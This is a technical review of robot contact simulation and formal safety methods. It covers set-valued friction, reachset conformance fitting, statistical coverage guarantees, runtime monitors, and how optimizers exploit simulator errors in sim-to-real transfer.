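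Each program ran 16 copies of the scene from identical starting conditions. In three of the six better programs, the final cube positions differed between pairs of copies by an average of 4.2 to 4.8 cm. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to rounding errors, which depend on the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers and grow with repeated contacts. Here numerical error was about as large as the gap between simulation and reality.

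He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, tuned MuJoCo's contact constants on 10 real collisions between a robot arm and 3D-printed blocks, then tested them on 100 others. MuJoCo predicted the result to within 10 per cent in 64 per cent of collisions with a half-cylinder, 50 per cent with a square block and 49 per cent with a triangular one. Adding a small neural network, trained on simulated collisions and adjusted with the same 10 real ones, raised these figures to 76, 55 and 54 per cent. MuJoCo still did not reproduce how the square block's rotation slowed, which He and colleagues think is due to friction that resists twisting.

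Jing, Bandi and colleagues argue in *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) that adjusting a few constants is not enough for tasks with complicated contact, because much of the error changes with the state of the system. The free-impact experiments support this, but the robot landings and grabs show that a few constants can be enough when only the overall motion matters.

### Friction as a set-valued law

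Coulomb friction is already a differential inclusion, even when the engineer knows μ exactly. Suppose someone pushes a 1 kg block with a force of 2 N on a floor where μ is 0.3. Friction can reach 2.94 N, so the velocity v follows

v′ ∈ 2 − 2.94 S(v)

Here S(v) is 1 when the block slides forward, −1 when it slides backward, and the whole interval from −1 to 1 when it is at rest. The mathematician Aleksei Filippov developed a general theory of equations with such jumps, in which an interval fills the gap between the values on either side. Without the interval, friction could not equal the 2 N needed to keep the block still.

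Although the friction law allows many rates of change when the block is at rest, only one motion satisfies it. If the block started to slide forward, friction would exceed the push and stop it at once, so it stays where it is. Similarly, a block that slides freely at 3 m/s stops after 1.02 seconds and remains at rest.

A disturbance set with the same limits represents a force the engineer does not know. If that force can have any value between −2.94 and 2.94 N at any time, it can push a resting block up to 1.47 m in either direction within a second. An enclosure of these motions is correct, since real friction stays within the limits, but it includes motions in which friction sets the block moving. Under Coulomb's law, friction adjusts to the other forces and cannot do this. A solver that treats friction as an unknown disturbance therefore discards most of what the law implies.

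### No solution, or several

Even exact Coulomb friction can make the equations of rigid bodies break down. The mathematician and later French prime minister Paul Painlevé drew attention to this in 1895. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, explain it with a falling rod whose lower tip slides along the floor ahead of its centre of mass. The tip's upward acceleration is

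a = b + pN

where N is the normal force, b is the acceleration the tip would have without contact, and

p = (1/m)[1 + (ℓ²/r²)(cos²θ − μ sin θ cos θ)]

Here m is the rod's mass, θ its angle to the floor, ℓ the distance from its centre of mass to the tip, and r its radius of gyration, which measures how far the mass lies from the centre. Usually p is positive, so the floor can push just hard enough to stop the tip from sinking. But friction also turns the rod, which drives the tip downward and can make p negative. For a uniform rod at about 63 degrees with μ = 1.5, p is −0.2/m, so a harder push from the floor makes the tip accelerate downward faster.

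If b is negative, the equations have no solution, because the tip would enter the floor without a contact force and any upward force would increase its downward acceleration. If b is positive, there are two solutions, one in which the tip lifts off with no contact force and one in which it stays on the floor with a force of 5mb.

A uniform rod needs a friction coefficient above 4/3 for p to become negative, which is higher than most materials provide. But the threshold depends on how the mass is distributed, and it falls to 0.29 if r is a seventh of ℓ. Champneys and Várkonyi link the same mechanism to the juddering of chalk pushed across a blackboard and of robot arms pushed across rough surfaces. The chalk does move, and they call the paradox a failure of the theory, not a puzzle about the real world.

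Replacing the rigid floor with a very stiff spring resolves most cases with a single contact in a plane, but leaves some ambiguous. Várkonyi (2016), in *Dynamics of mechanical systems with multiple sliding contacts*, found that allowing sudden impulses does not always restore a solution when there are several sliding contacts.

Simultaneous impacts are a more common source of ambiguity. Halm and Posa (2021), in *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous Frictional Impact*, give the example of a phone that falls flat onto two corners. If both corners strike together, the phone may stop. If the left corner strikes first, the phone can pivot onto the right corner and lift the left one. If the right corner strikes first, the reverse can happen. For a 14 cm phone falling at 2 m/s, a tilt of a tenth of a degree separates the two impacts by about 0.12 milliseconds. In one standard model, a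 walking robot taking a very wide step can also have three different outcomes.

Halm and Posa therefore built a model that produces the outcomes of every possible order of impacts, including overlapping ones. They proved that the model always has a solution and that every impact ends. The set of outcomes often has gaps, so an average with a margin around it describes the set poorly. For example, the average of the phone's two pivoting motions has no rotation. Their algorithm approximates the set by random sampling, with a known probability of coming close to every outcome, but a proof of safety would need a set that certainly contains them all.

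The guarantee for smooth equations relied on their having exactly one solution, which the contact equations in these cases do not. When there are several solutions, the enclosure has to contain all of them, and following the one a simulator selects proves nothing about the others. When there are none, the statement that every solution avoids a wall is true only because there are no solutions, so the solver must also prove that one exists. An engineer can restore uniqueness by softening the contact model, but the enclosure then applies only to the softened model.

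### What a parameter box covers

A range for μ works well when an object mainly slides. If μ is constant but lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35, a block moving at 1 m/s stops after 15 to 20 cm, and an enclosure can include every case. For a landing or a grab, a rigid model with measured constants may also be adequate if the engineer adds a margin for the remaining error. That margin must be larger than the 3.1 per cent found by van Steen and colleagues, because their figure is an average.

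Widening the parameter ranges does not solve the problem for objects that bounce freely. The percentages that Fazeli and colleagues report already allow a new pair of constants for every impact, which is more freedom than a parameter box gives. The form of the models prevents them from reproducing the remaining impacts, whatever constants are used.

A solver could instead allow every impulse in the permitted part of the energy ellipse. For the disc, all possible values of μ and e together give rightward speeds from 0 to 3 m/s and rebound speeds from 0 to 2 m/s. The energy limit allows a region about three times as large, with speeds up to 4.6 m/s left or right and 2.6 m/s upward. This region includes spin reversal without a theory of its cause, but after a few bounces the enclosure would probably be too wide to use. It would still omit the twist from a contact patch. To add a realistic range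 for the twist, or to rule out impulses that never occur, the engineer would have to fit the set to measured impacts.

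## Whether a bound fitted to measurements holds beyond them

An engineer who fits a disturbance set to recorded impacts knows that it covers those impacts, but a safety proof requires the set to cover every impact the machine will ever have, including unrecorded ones.

### How a safety proof transfers to a machine

Reachset conformance allows a safety proof for a model to apply to the machine. A model is reachset conformant if, for every allowed starting state and sequence of commands, its reachable set contains every output the machine can produce at each moment. An output is a measurable quantity, such as a position or a force. If a conformant model's reachable set never includes a contact force above 300 N, the machine can never exert one.

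Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, describe reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety. It is necessary because any output outside the model's set could be unsafe.

A reachable set describes one moment at a time, so it does not show which outputs can follow each other. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, give the example of a pendulum model in which a nudge moves the pendulum to an angle of either +a or −a, where it stays for the next time step. The reachable set at both steps consists of +a and −a. If a real pendulum moves from +a to −a, both positions lie in the model's reachable sets, even though the model does not allow that move. A proof that the angle never exceeds a would still hold for the real pendulum, but a proof that the pendulum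 never changes sides would not.

Two stronger relations exclude such cases:

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What transfers to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each output at its own moment | Proofs that the machine never produces certain outputs |
| Trace conformance | Each whole sequence of outputs, in a single motion | Also proofs about the order of outputs |
| Simulation conformance | Each sequence of internal states and outputs together | Also proofs about the internal states |

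"Simulation" here has its computer science meaning, in which one system simulates another by matching it step by step. This relation requires measurements of the whole state, including quantities such as joint velocities that many robots do not measure directly. It also requires larger sets, which for a simulated quadrotor were 67 per cent wider in each output than those for reachset conformance. Trace conformance needed sets almost the same size as those for reachset conformance, yet the models fitted only for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new sequences.

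All three definitions cover every run the machine could make, but engineers can check only the runs they have recorded. Lützow and Althoff write that reachset conformance can be checked for the given samples "but not be proven in general".

### Fitting the disturbance sets

Researchers usually fit the sets in these steps:

1. They start with a model without disturbances, which they derive from physical laws or earlier data.
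2. They add unknown inputs where the model may be wrong. An unknown input to the rate of change turns the equation into a differential inclusion. Others can represent sensor errors or an uncertain jump in velocity at an impact.
3. They choose a shape for each disturbance set, such as a box, but leave its size open.
4. They run the undisturbed model with the starting state and commands of each recording, and subtract its output from the measured one.
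5. They require that disturbances within the sets could have produced each remaining difference.
6. Among all sizes that meet this requirement, they choose those that make the reachable sets smallest.

For a linear model, the last two steps form a linear program, a problem of minimizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, which standard software solves efficiently. Researchers approximate a nonlinear model as linear around each recorded run.

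Suppose a model predicts the position of a cart. Each second, an unknown disturbance can shift the real cart by up to w mm from the prediction, and the position sensor can be wrong by up to v mm. After k seconds, the measured and predicted positions can differ by up to kw + v. In the recordings, the largest differences are 3 mm after one second, 4 mm after two and 6 mm after three. The linear program is

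minimize 6w + 3v

subject to w + v ≥ 3, 2w + v ≥ 4, 3w + v ≥ 6, w ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0

The quantity 6w + 3v is the sum of the bounds at the three times. The solution is w = v = 1.5, which allows differences of 3, 4.5 and 6 mm. At one and three seconds, the bound equals the largest recorded difference. Minimization always shrinks the sets until they touch some of the recordings, so a slightly more extreme run can fall outside.

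Numerical error can also make the fitted bound too small. A program that overestimates reachable sets may enclose a measurement only because of its overestimate, and a more accurate program with the same bound would leave that measurement out. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the safety proof to use either the same program as the fit or one that overestimates more.

Linear approximations cause a similar problem. When Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff ignored the approximation error for the quadrotor, its nonlinear model reproduced about 90 per cent of runs under simulation conformance. This share fell to about 70 per cent as they made the disturbances 16 times larger. Widening the sets to allow for the approximation error raised the share to about 96 per cent for new runs, and made the reachable sets 7 to 30 per cent larger.

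### A robot striking a board

Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, tested how far such a fit extends. They had two three-joint robot arms of different lengths strike a wooden board and pull away. Their model switched between free motion and contact, and treated the board as a spring with a damper. The disturbance sets covered errors in the motion, the measurements and the switch between the two phases. They searched over constants such as mass and stiffness, and for each choice used a linear program to find the best disturbance sets.

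The arms struck at seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s, five times at each speed. Each recording lasted two seconds and contained 2,000 measurements. Tang and Althoff fitted the model to small selections of these recordings and compared it with others:

| Recordings used for the fit | Recordings checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s | Robot A at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s | All measurements inside the reachable sets |
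| The same ten | Robot A at 0.25 m/s | Not well captured |
| The same ten and one of robot A at 0.25 m/s | Robot A at 0.225 and 0.25 m/s | All measurements inside |
| The same ten and one of robot B at 0.2 m/s | Both robots at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s | All inside except for a brief excursion by robot B |

The ten recordings were enough to cover speeds between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, where the same physical effects occur. At 0.25 m/s, the collision noticeably tilted the robot's mounting. The model has no variable for this tilt, which caused larger errors than any in the slower recordings.

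Adding one recording at 0.25 m/s solved the problem because the fit then widened the disturbance sets. The equations still left out the tilt. During contact, the allowance for error in the measured force grew from about 154 N to 240 N in either direction. Tang and Althoff use 300 N as an example of a safety limit, so the extra width could easily prevent a proof that the robot stays below it.

The engineers also had to know to test at that speed. Both robots normally work at up to 0.2 m/s, and faster collisions can produce forces above 300 N and damage the arm. Engineers may therefore have the most reason to avoid the tests that are most likely to reveal a missing effect.

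The bound transferred almost completely to robot B, although robot B behaved very differently from robot A. At 0.1 m/s, some of robot B's measured heights lay outside the reachable set by less than 0.2 mm for about 0.05 seconds. Even this small excess disproves reachset conformance for robot B, because the definition allows no exceptions. Tang and Althoff suggest adding more recordings or widening the set by hand.

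### What a statistical guarantee promises

With enough recordings, scenario theory can statistically bound how often new runs will fall outside the sets. The bound does not require an accurate model or a known noise distribution.

The cart's fit has two adjustable sizes, w and v, so at most two of the recorded runs determine it, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. A new run falls outside the sets fitted to n recorded runs only if including it would have changed the fit. It must then be one of the two or fewer runs that determine the fit to all n + 1. If the runs are in random order, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new run falls outside the fitted sets is at most 2/(n + 1).

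With d adjustable sizes, the same argument gives

average coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1)

Coverage is the probability that a new run lies entirely within the model's sets. The average is over all the collections of n recordings that the engineer might have obtained, so an unlucky collection could give a worse result. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also state a bound for a single collection:

P(coverage ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

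The sum, which runs from i = 0 to d − 1, is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For a pendulum model with five adjustable sizes, 500 recordings guarantee coverage of at least 95 per cent with confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Raising the coverage to 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

One test of the theory used a simulated pendulum 5 per cent longer than the one in the model. Of 2,400 fits, five had coverage below the lower bound that the theory gives with 99 per cent confidence, and the theory allows up to 24. The fitted sets accounted for the error in length even though nobody had corrected it in the model.

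Such a guarantee is much weaker than an enclosure, because it permits misses and applies only to runs of the same length as the recordings. The researchers also fitted a model of an industrial robot to 200 half-second recordings. With seven adjustable sizes, the formula guarantees average coverage of 96.5 per cent, and the model covered about 98 per cent of new recordings. At the 98 per cent rate, if misses were independent, the sets would contain all 120 half-second pieces of a minute's motion only about 9 per cent of the time.

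The guarantee also depends on how the engineers collected the recordings. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff assume the recorded runs and the new run are independent samples from the same distribution. In the industrial robot test, the researchers drew both the fitting and test recordings at random from the same 34 trajectories. The result is therefore little evidence about other kinds of trajectories. If engineers design their tests to provoke unusual behavior, the guarantee applies to further tests of that design, not to everyday use.

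Tang and Althoff's ten recordings provide no guarantee of this kind. They chose the speeds deliberately, and their model has 14 adjustable sizes for the start of contact and the contact phase alone. The formula gives no guarantee when there are fewer recordings than sizes. Their success at intermediate speeds is good experimental evidence, but it does not bound the probability of a miss.

### Testing parts separately

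Engineers often want to test components before the whole machine exists. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. If each part's model contains every behavior of that part, the connected models contain every behavior of the assembled machine.

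The statistical guarantees for the parts also combine. A run of the assembled machine can fall outside the combined model only if at least one part falls outside its own model, so the probability of a miss is at most the sum of the parts' probabilities. If two parts each have an average coverage of at least 98 per cent, the combined model has at least 96 per cent. The proof requires each part's test runs and its run inside the machine to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A component tested on a bench with smooth commands may not meet this condition if the rest of the machine sends it abrupt ones.

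Lützow, Urbano and colleagues demonstrated the method on a car brake. They recorded eight braking tests at different temperatures, with dry, wet and previously corroded surfaces. A model fitted to six of them also enclosed the other two. But the fit had six adjustable sizes. The formula therefore guarantees an average coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent, before counting the six constants they tuned on the same data. A guarantee of 95 per cent would take 119 recordings.

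All eight tests also used the same brake disc and pad, the same starting speed of 100 km/h and the same commanded pressure of 54 bar. More tests under the same conditions would not extend the guarantee to gentle braking. The researchers say that useful guarantees would need far more tests, including some with different commands.

The researchers then doubled the gain of the pressure controller, which determines how strongly it reacts to an error. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it left the range that the old model allowed. One recording of the modified brake was enough to widen the sets around the new behavior, but not to provide a useful statistical guarantee. Until engineers have enough new recordings, the researchers recommend widening the sets by a margin based on judgment or experience, though they say this carries no statistical guarantee.

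### When someone optimizes the controller

A new controller changes which motions the machine makes. Suppose at most 5 per cent of runs fall outside the model's sets under the old controller. If the new controller makes no kind of run more than four times as likely, at most 20 per cent will fall outside. If it produces motions that never occurred under the old one, the old recordings give no limit on that percentage.

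Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, encountered this problem with a six-joint robot arm. They recorded the arm for 33 minutes under a hand-tuned controller and started a new test case at every sample, which gave 497,880 overlapping cases for each joint. They fitted six models of increasing detail, each with disturbance sets large enough to enclose the data. An optimizer then adjusted the controller to minimize the predicted tracking error.

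The simplest model left out the communication delay and the observer, a program that estimates the joint velocities. For the first joint, the controller optimized with this model had a natural frequency of 100 radians per second, compared with 20 for the hand-tuned one. The natural frequency sets how quickly the controller is meant to correct an error. On the real robot, the controllers optimized with this model caused instability. The most detailed model included both the delay and the observer and gave a frequency of about 19. Its controllers worked on the first attempt for all six joints.

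The delay explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues assumed that signals take 4 milliseconds in each direction. The total delay of 8 milliseconds makes the response lag by about 9 degrees of a cycle for a motion at 20 radians per second, and by about 46 degrees at 100 radians per second. The disturbance sets were large enough to cover the delay's small effect in the recordings, but the optimization then produced a controller that made this effect much larger.

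The number of test cases did not ensure that the bound would hold beyond them. The coverage formula does not apply here, because the test cases overlapped and all came from the old controller. If it did apply, it would suggest a figure above 99.999 per cent for the simplest model, which has four adjustable sizes. Liu and colleagues did not claim such coverage. They add that a machine is not necessarily stable just because a reachset-conformant model of it is.

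Their remedy is to run the robot with the optimized controller, add the new recordings to the data, and repeat the fit and the optimization until the new recordings stay within the sets. This can reveal errors that did not show up in the original data, but some of the trial runs may be unstable and dangerous. Recordings that influenced the choice of controller are also no longer an independent sample. To regain the statistical guarantee, the engineers would have to stop changing the controller and then fit the sets to a fresh sample of runs.

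### Checking the model during operation

Instead of predicting whether future runs will fit the model, a machine can check its current run. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from the premise that every model deviates from the real world. Their method works as follows:

1. Engineers prove that a model of the controller and its physical surroundings is safe.
2. Software converts the model into a condition on two successive sets of measurements, and proves the conversion correct. The condition holds only if the model allows some motion from the earlier measurements to the later ones.
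3. During operation, a program called a monitor evaluates the condition at every sample.
4. If the condition fails, a fallback controller takes over, for example by braking.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains why the robot checks a condition derived from the model instead of running the model itself. The model contains differential equations and allows many possible motions, so it is unsuitable for fast execution, whereas the derived condition needs only the measured values. Another monitor can check the controller's commands before the robot carries them out, so the controller does not need its own safety proof.

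A monitor would have detected the missing air resistance in the dropped-ball example. Suppose the model has no drag but allows the acceleration to differ from 9.81 m/s² by up to 0.5 m/s², and a sensor measures the speed every 0.1 seconds. For the light ball, which has a terminal speed of 30 m/s, drag exceeds this allowance once the ball reaches about 6.8 m/s. The monitor reports a violation 0.8 seconds after release, when the ball has fallen about 3 m of the 100 m. Someone planning to catch it at 4.6 seconds would have almost four seconds to change the plan.

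Researchers have used such monitors on real machines and in simulations. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the controller's executable code and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The robot's safety then depends on whether its physical surroundings behave as modelled, which the monitors check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses monitors to find discrepancies between a simulation of self-driving cars and the formally verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares a model of a bouncing ball with a real ball, whose motion violates the monitors' conditions even when they allow for some uncertainty.

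A monitor will keep triggering the fallback on harmless deviations if its disturbance set is too small, and will miss real problems if the set is too large. A model that is only reachset conformant can also cause false alarms, because the monitor checks each step from one measurement to the next. In experiments by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, models fitted only for reachset conformance failed this kind of step-by-step test on every new run. An engineer who plans to monitor a model should therefore fit it for simulation conformance, or allow explicitly for sensor errors and unmeasured states.

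### When the warning comes too late

A monitor can recognize a violation only after the violation has begun, because it compares measurements that the machine has already taken. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that its monitors detect a violation at the earliest possible sample. According to the model, the machine could recover if the fallback acted when the violation began. But the fallback acts at least one sample later, on a real machine that has just departed from the model.

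For example, a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. In its model, the brakes slow it at 4 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 0.5 m to stop. The controller starts braking 0.6 m from the wall, which was proved safe under that assumption. But the floor is wet, and the robot slows at only 2 m/s². A monitor that checks the speed every 0.05 seconds detects the problem at the first sample after braking begins. By then the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and needs 0.9 m to stop. The fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

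The ball's monitor gave a useful warning because drag affected the motion from the start and grew gradually. The robot's monitor could not give one because the motion looked normal until the robot needed its brakes. A fallback therefore needs its own bound on how badly the brakes can perform, and engineers have to get that bound from tests on wet floors as well as dry ones.

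## Whether an optimizer seeks out what the model omits

Liu and colleagues' simplest model omitted a communication delay, which caused no trouble until an optimizer used the model to tune the robot arm's controller. An optimizer can end up relying on a model's errors without looking for them. Experiments are needed to determine how often this spoils the result, and many policies trained in simulation do work on real robots.

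### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a model gives each design i a score Sᵢ equal to its true value Vᵢ plus an error Eᵢ:

Sᵢ = Vᵢ + Eᵢ

The errors average zero, so no design starts with an advantage. But a design can come first because it is good, because its error raises its score, or both, so the winner's error is positive on average.

If all the designs are equally good, their scores differ only because of errors. When these errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 scores is too high by about 2.5 on average. The average excess rises to 3.2 for 1,000 designs and 4.9 for a million, even though the design chosen is no better.

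The general proof is short. The highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular design, including the truly best one. Taking averages gives

average winning score ≥ best true value ≥ average true value of the winner

Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse in a decision analysis paper of that name. The online reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three equally good options, where the excess is 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures and confirmed that the effect shrinks as the true values move apart. With two designs and the same kind of errors, the average excess is 0.56 if the designs are equally good, 0.21 if their true values differ by 2, and 0.01 if they differ by 4.

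An error that adds the same amount to every score makes the predictions wrong but doesn't change which design an optimizer chooses. Errors that differ between designs can change the choice, by raising or lowering a design's score relative to the others. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated test in which a robot puts a can down correctly. The can's speed then jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one time step, with no part of the robot touching it, and the test records a failure. An optimizer would avoid the behaviour that triggers such a fault, and might reject a good policy as a result. If a fault raised the score instead, the optimizer would repeat the behaviour that triggered it.

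Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the result for robots and called it the simulation optimization bias. They considered a policy trained in n simulators whose constants, such as masses and friction coefficients, come from a probability distribution. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average score of a policy with settings θ in those n simulators, and J(θ) its average over the whole distribution. The bias is

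b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

In one example, a catapult on either Mars or Venus will shoot a person straight up, and the person can adjust the spring to keep the expected height low. With 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was about 0.9 m. More draws reduce the bias, but they would not help if the catapult were on a planet the model leaves out, such as Jupiter.

The loss from trusting a model also has an upper limit. Suppose no error is larger than ε in either direction. The chosen design scores at least as well as the truly best one, so

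V_chosen ≥ S_chosen − ε ≥ S_best − ε ≥ V_best − 2ε

The loss is therefore at most twice the largest error. It can be that large, because a model with errors of 1 may give a score of 9 both to a design worth 10 and to a design worth 8.

If model and parameter errors change a score by at most ε_M, and numerical errors change it by at most ε_N, the loss is at most 2ε_M + 2ε_N. Exact integration removes the 2ε_N term, which is a real gain when the simulator has faults such as the spurious energy that Euler's method creates, but it leaves 2ε_M unchanged. The bound ε_M also has to hold for every design the optimizer might choose, including untested ones.

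### A block near an edge

Suppose a launcher pushes a block along a table towards an edge 1 m away. The block should slide as far as possible without passing the edge, and the designer can choose only the launch speed v. With a constant friction coefficient μ, the block slides

d = v²/(2μg)

The designer believes μ lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The lowest friction gives the longest slide, so the fastest safe launch is √(2 × 0.25 × 9.81 × 1), or 2.215 m/s. The formula is exact, so there is no numerical error, and the block stays on the table for every μ in the range.

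Now suppose the real friction coefficient is 0.25 below 2 m/s but 0.20 above it. Starting at 2.215 m/s, the block slides 0.231 m before it slows to 2 m/s, and it would need another 0.815 m to stop. The total is 1.046 m, so the block reaches the edge at about 0.48 m/s and falls.

| Launch speed | Longest slide in the model | Real slide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.500 m/s | 0.459 m | 0.459 m |
| 1.981 m/s | 0.800 m | 0.800 m |
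| 2.100 m/s | 0.899 m | 0.920 m |
| 2.173 m/s | 0.963 m | 1.000 m |
| 2.215 m/s | 1.000 m | 1.046 m (falls) |

The optimizer's choice of speed fails every time, whereas only 1.9 per cent of launches would fail if someone picked speeds at random between 0 and 2.215 m/s. The chance that none of fifty such random launches would fail is 39 per cent.

Longer slides need higher speeds, so the optimizer chose the highest speed the model allowed. The model was wrong only at high speeds, where friction changed, so the optimizer reached that change without searching for it. If friction had risen to 0.30 above 2 m/s instead, the same launch would have stopped safely after 0.97 m.

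The model's distance was wrong by less than 5 cm, but the loss in score was much larger. If the score is the distance when the block stays on the table and zero when it falls, the model predicts a score of 1 when the true score is 0. A small physical error can cause a large error in the score when the best design is at a limit.

A differential inclusion that lets friction vary between 0.20 and 0.35 gives a launch speed of 1.981 m/s. The block then slides 0.80 m and stays on the table, stopping 20 cm short of the distance it could have reached if the designer had known the real friction law and launched at 2.173 m/s. A range of constant values from 0.20 to 0.35 would give the same launch speed, because constant low friction is the worst case, but only the inclusion's proof covers friction that changes during the slide. With either method, the designer needs a reason to include 0.20, and tests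 below 2 m/s would not provide one.

### Two precedents from control theory

Control engineers met this problem long before robots learned in simulators. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control estimates a system's state from incomplete, noisy measurements and computes the feedback that minimizes an average penalty on error and control effort. If the controller can measure the whole state directly, optimal feedback is guaranteed to tolerate large errors in the actuator's strength. In 1978 John Doyle found that this guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state.

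His counterexample has two variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

The controller measures only x₁, with some noise, and chooses the command u. The disturbance w is random noise of intensity σ, and the cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(fd), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

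When q and σ are both 1, an actuator 5.6 per cent stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. When both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. A larger q gives accuracy more weight relative to control effort, so demanding better performance shrinks the margin. The cost function has no term for error in the actuator's strength, so nothing in the optimization keeps the exact optimum away from instability.

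Robust control developed in response to such results. Its designers specify which model errors the controller must tolerate, then look for the best performance in the worst of those cases. Doyle suggested a simpler fix, adding fictitious noise to the model during design, though the resulting controller is no longer optimal for the original model. In his example, with noise entering only where the command does, the controller tolerates an actuator up to 1.08 times as strong as modelled when the noise intensity is 1, and up to about 6 times as strong when it is a million.

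In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues studied controllers that keep adjusting their own gains during operation. The controller's design assumed a system with one slow mode, with a time constant of 1 second. The simulated system also had two well-damped modes about 15 times faster. Negative feedback cannot make the system unstable at any gain if it has only the slow mode, but with the fast modes included, a gain above about 17 makes it unstable.

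The adaptive rule changed each gain at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by a measured signal. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a nonzero average, so the gain drifts. With a constant command and a small disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle while the feedback gain kept growing, until the system became unstable. Halving the disturbance would make the instability take four times as long to appear, but would not prevent it. A command containing a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second caused instability much sooner, while a similar command at 8 radians per second caused none.

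The drift shows how automatic adjustment can move a system from conditions where an omission is harmless to conditions where it is harmful. It differs from an optimizer exploiting an error because it did not improve the controller's score in a faulty model.

In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recommended monitoring whether the signals carry enough information and, when they don't, adding test signals or switching off the adaptation. He summarized this as "don't fit a model to bad data". In 2011 Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved a formal result in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* for linear systems whose states the controller can measure. If the adjustable gains are kept inside a preset bound, every signal stays bounded for a stated class of omitted dynamics. The designer still needs to know that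 the omitted dynamics belong to that class. For delays the condition is strict, and essentially requires a system that is stable without control.

### Exploitation and ordinary mismatch in robots

A policy that works in simulation can fail on a robot for two reasons. The optimizer may have chosen the behaviour because an error in the simulator made it look good, which is active exploitation. Or the behaviour may have been a sensible choice that happened to fail under the real physics, which is ordinary mismatch. A low success rate on the robot is consistent with both, so to establish exploitation, researchers have to show that the policy gained something in the simulator that it would not gain in reality.

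*Into My Arms* (2026) reports a clear case involving idealized contact. The robot AIREC had to move a load from a bed to a wheelchair, and the simulator held the wheelchair fixed in place. Policies learned to push on the chair to help with the placement, hard enough to have tipped a real one over. The researchers enlarged the shape that the simulator used to detect collisions with the chair, and the robot then kept clear of the real chair. They do not say how many policies learned to push.

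Two other studies of contact are weaker evidence of exploitation. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, 6 of 20 real insertions succeeded. They attribute such failures to policies that exploit unrealistic contacts, but did not measure whether the failed policies had benefited from such contacts. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) trained a five-fingered hand to flip objects and turn screwdrivers. On the real hand, the policy succeeded in 7 of 50 flips. Its fingers still moved in a coordinated way, but they let go at the wrong moment, touched the wrong place or pressed too lightly, which looks like ordinary mismatch between simulation and reality.

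Muratore and colleagues trained policies to balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart, using the manufacturer's values for every constant. The policies solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two of the ball trials (40 per policy) and in all of the pole trials (10 per policy). Friction probably caused some of these failures. Muratore and colleagues suspect a wrong value for viscous friction in the ball balancer and unmodeled effects in the cart's worn plastic gear. Their theorem predicts that an optimizer will overestimate how well its policy performs, but the experiment cannot show whether the failures came from that effect or from friction that would have upset any policy.

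Missing actuator dynamics are an older problem. In 2018 Jie Tan and colleagues added a better motor model and the robot's delays to a simulator, then used it to teach a small four-legged robot to trot and gallop. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements from the motors of the larger robot ANYmal and used the network inside the simulator. The problem persists in *Into My Arms*, where the simulator calculated each joint's torque from a simple formula, while the real robot used a controller whose exact equations the researchers did not know. The simulated torques and joint positions diverged further from the real ones as the joints moved faster. This is ordinary mismatch, since nothing suggests that the policy benefited from it. The case of Liu and colleagues' robot arm is closer to exploitation, because their simplest model rewarded the faster controller.

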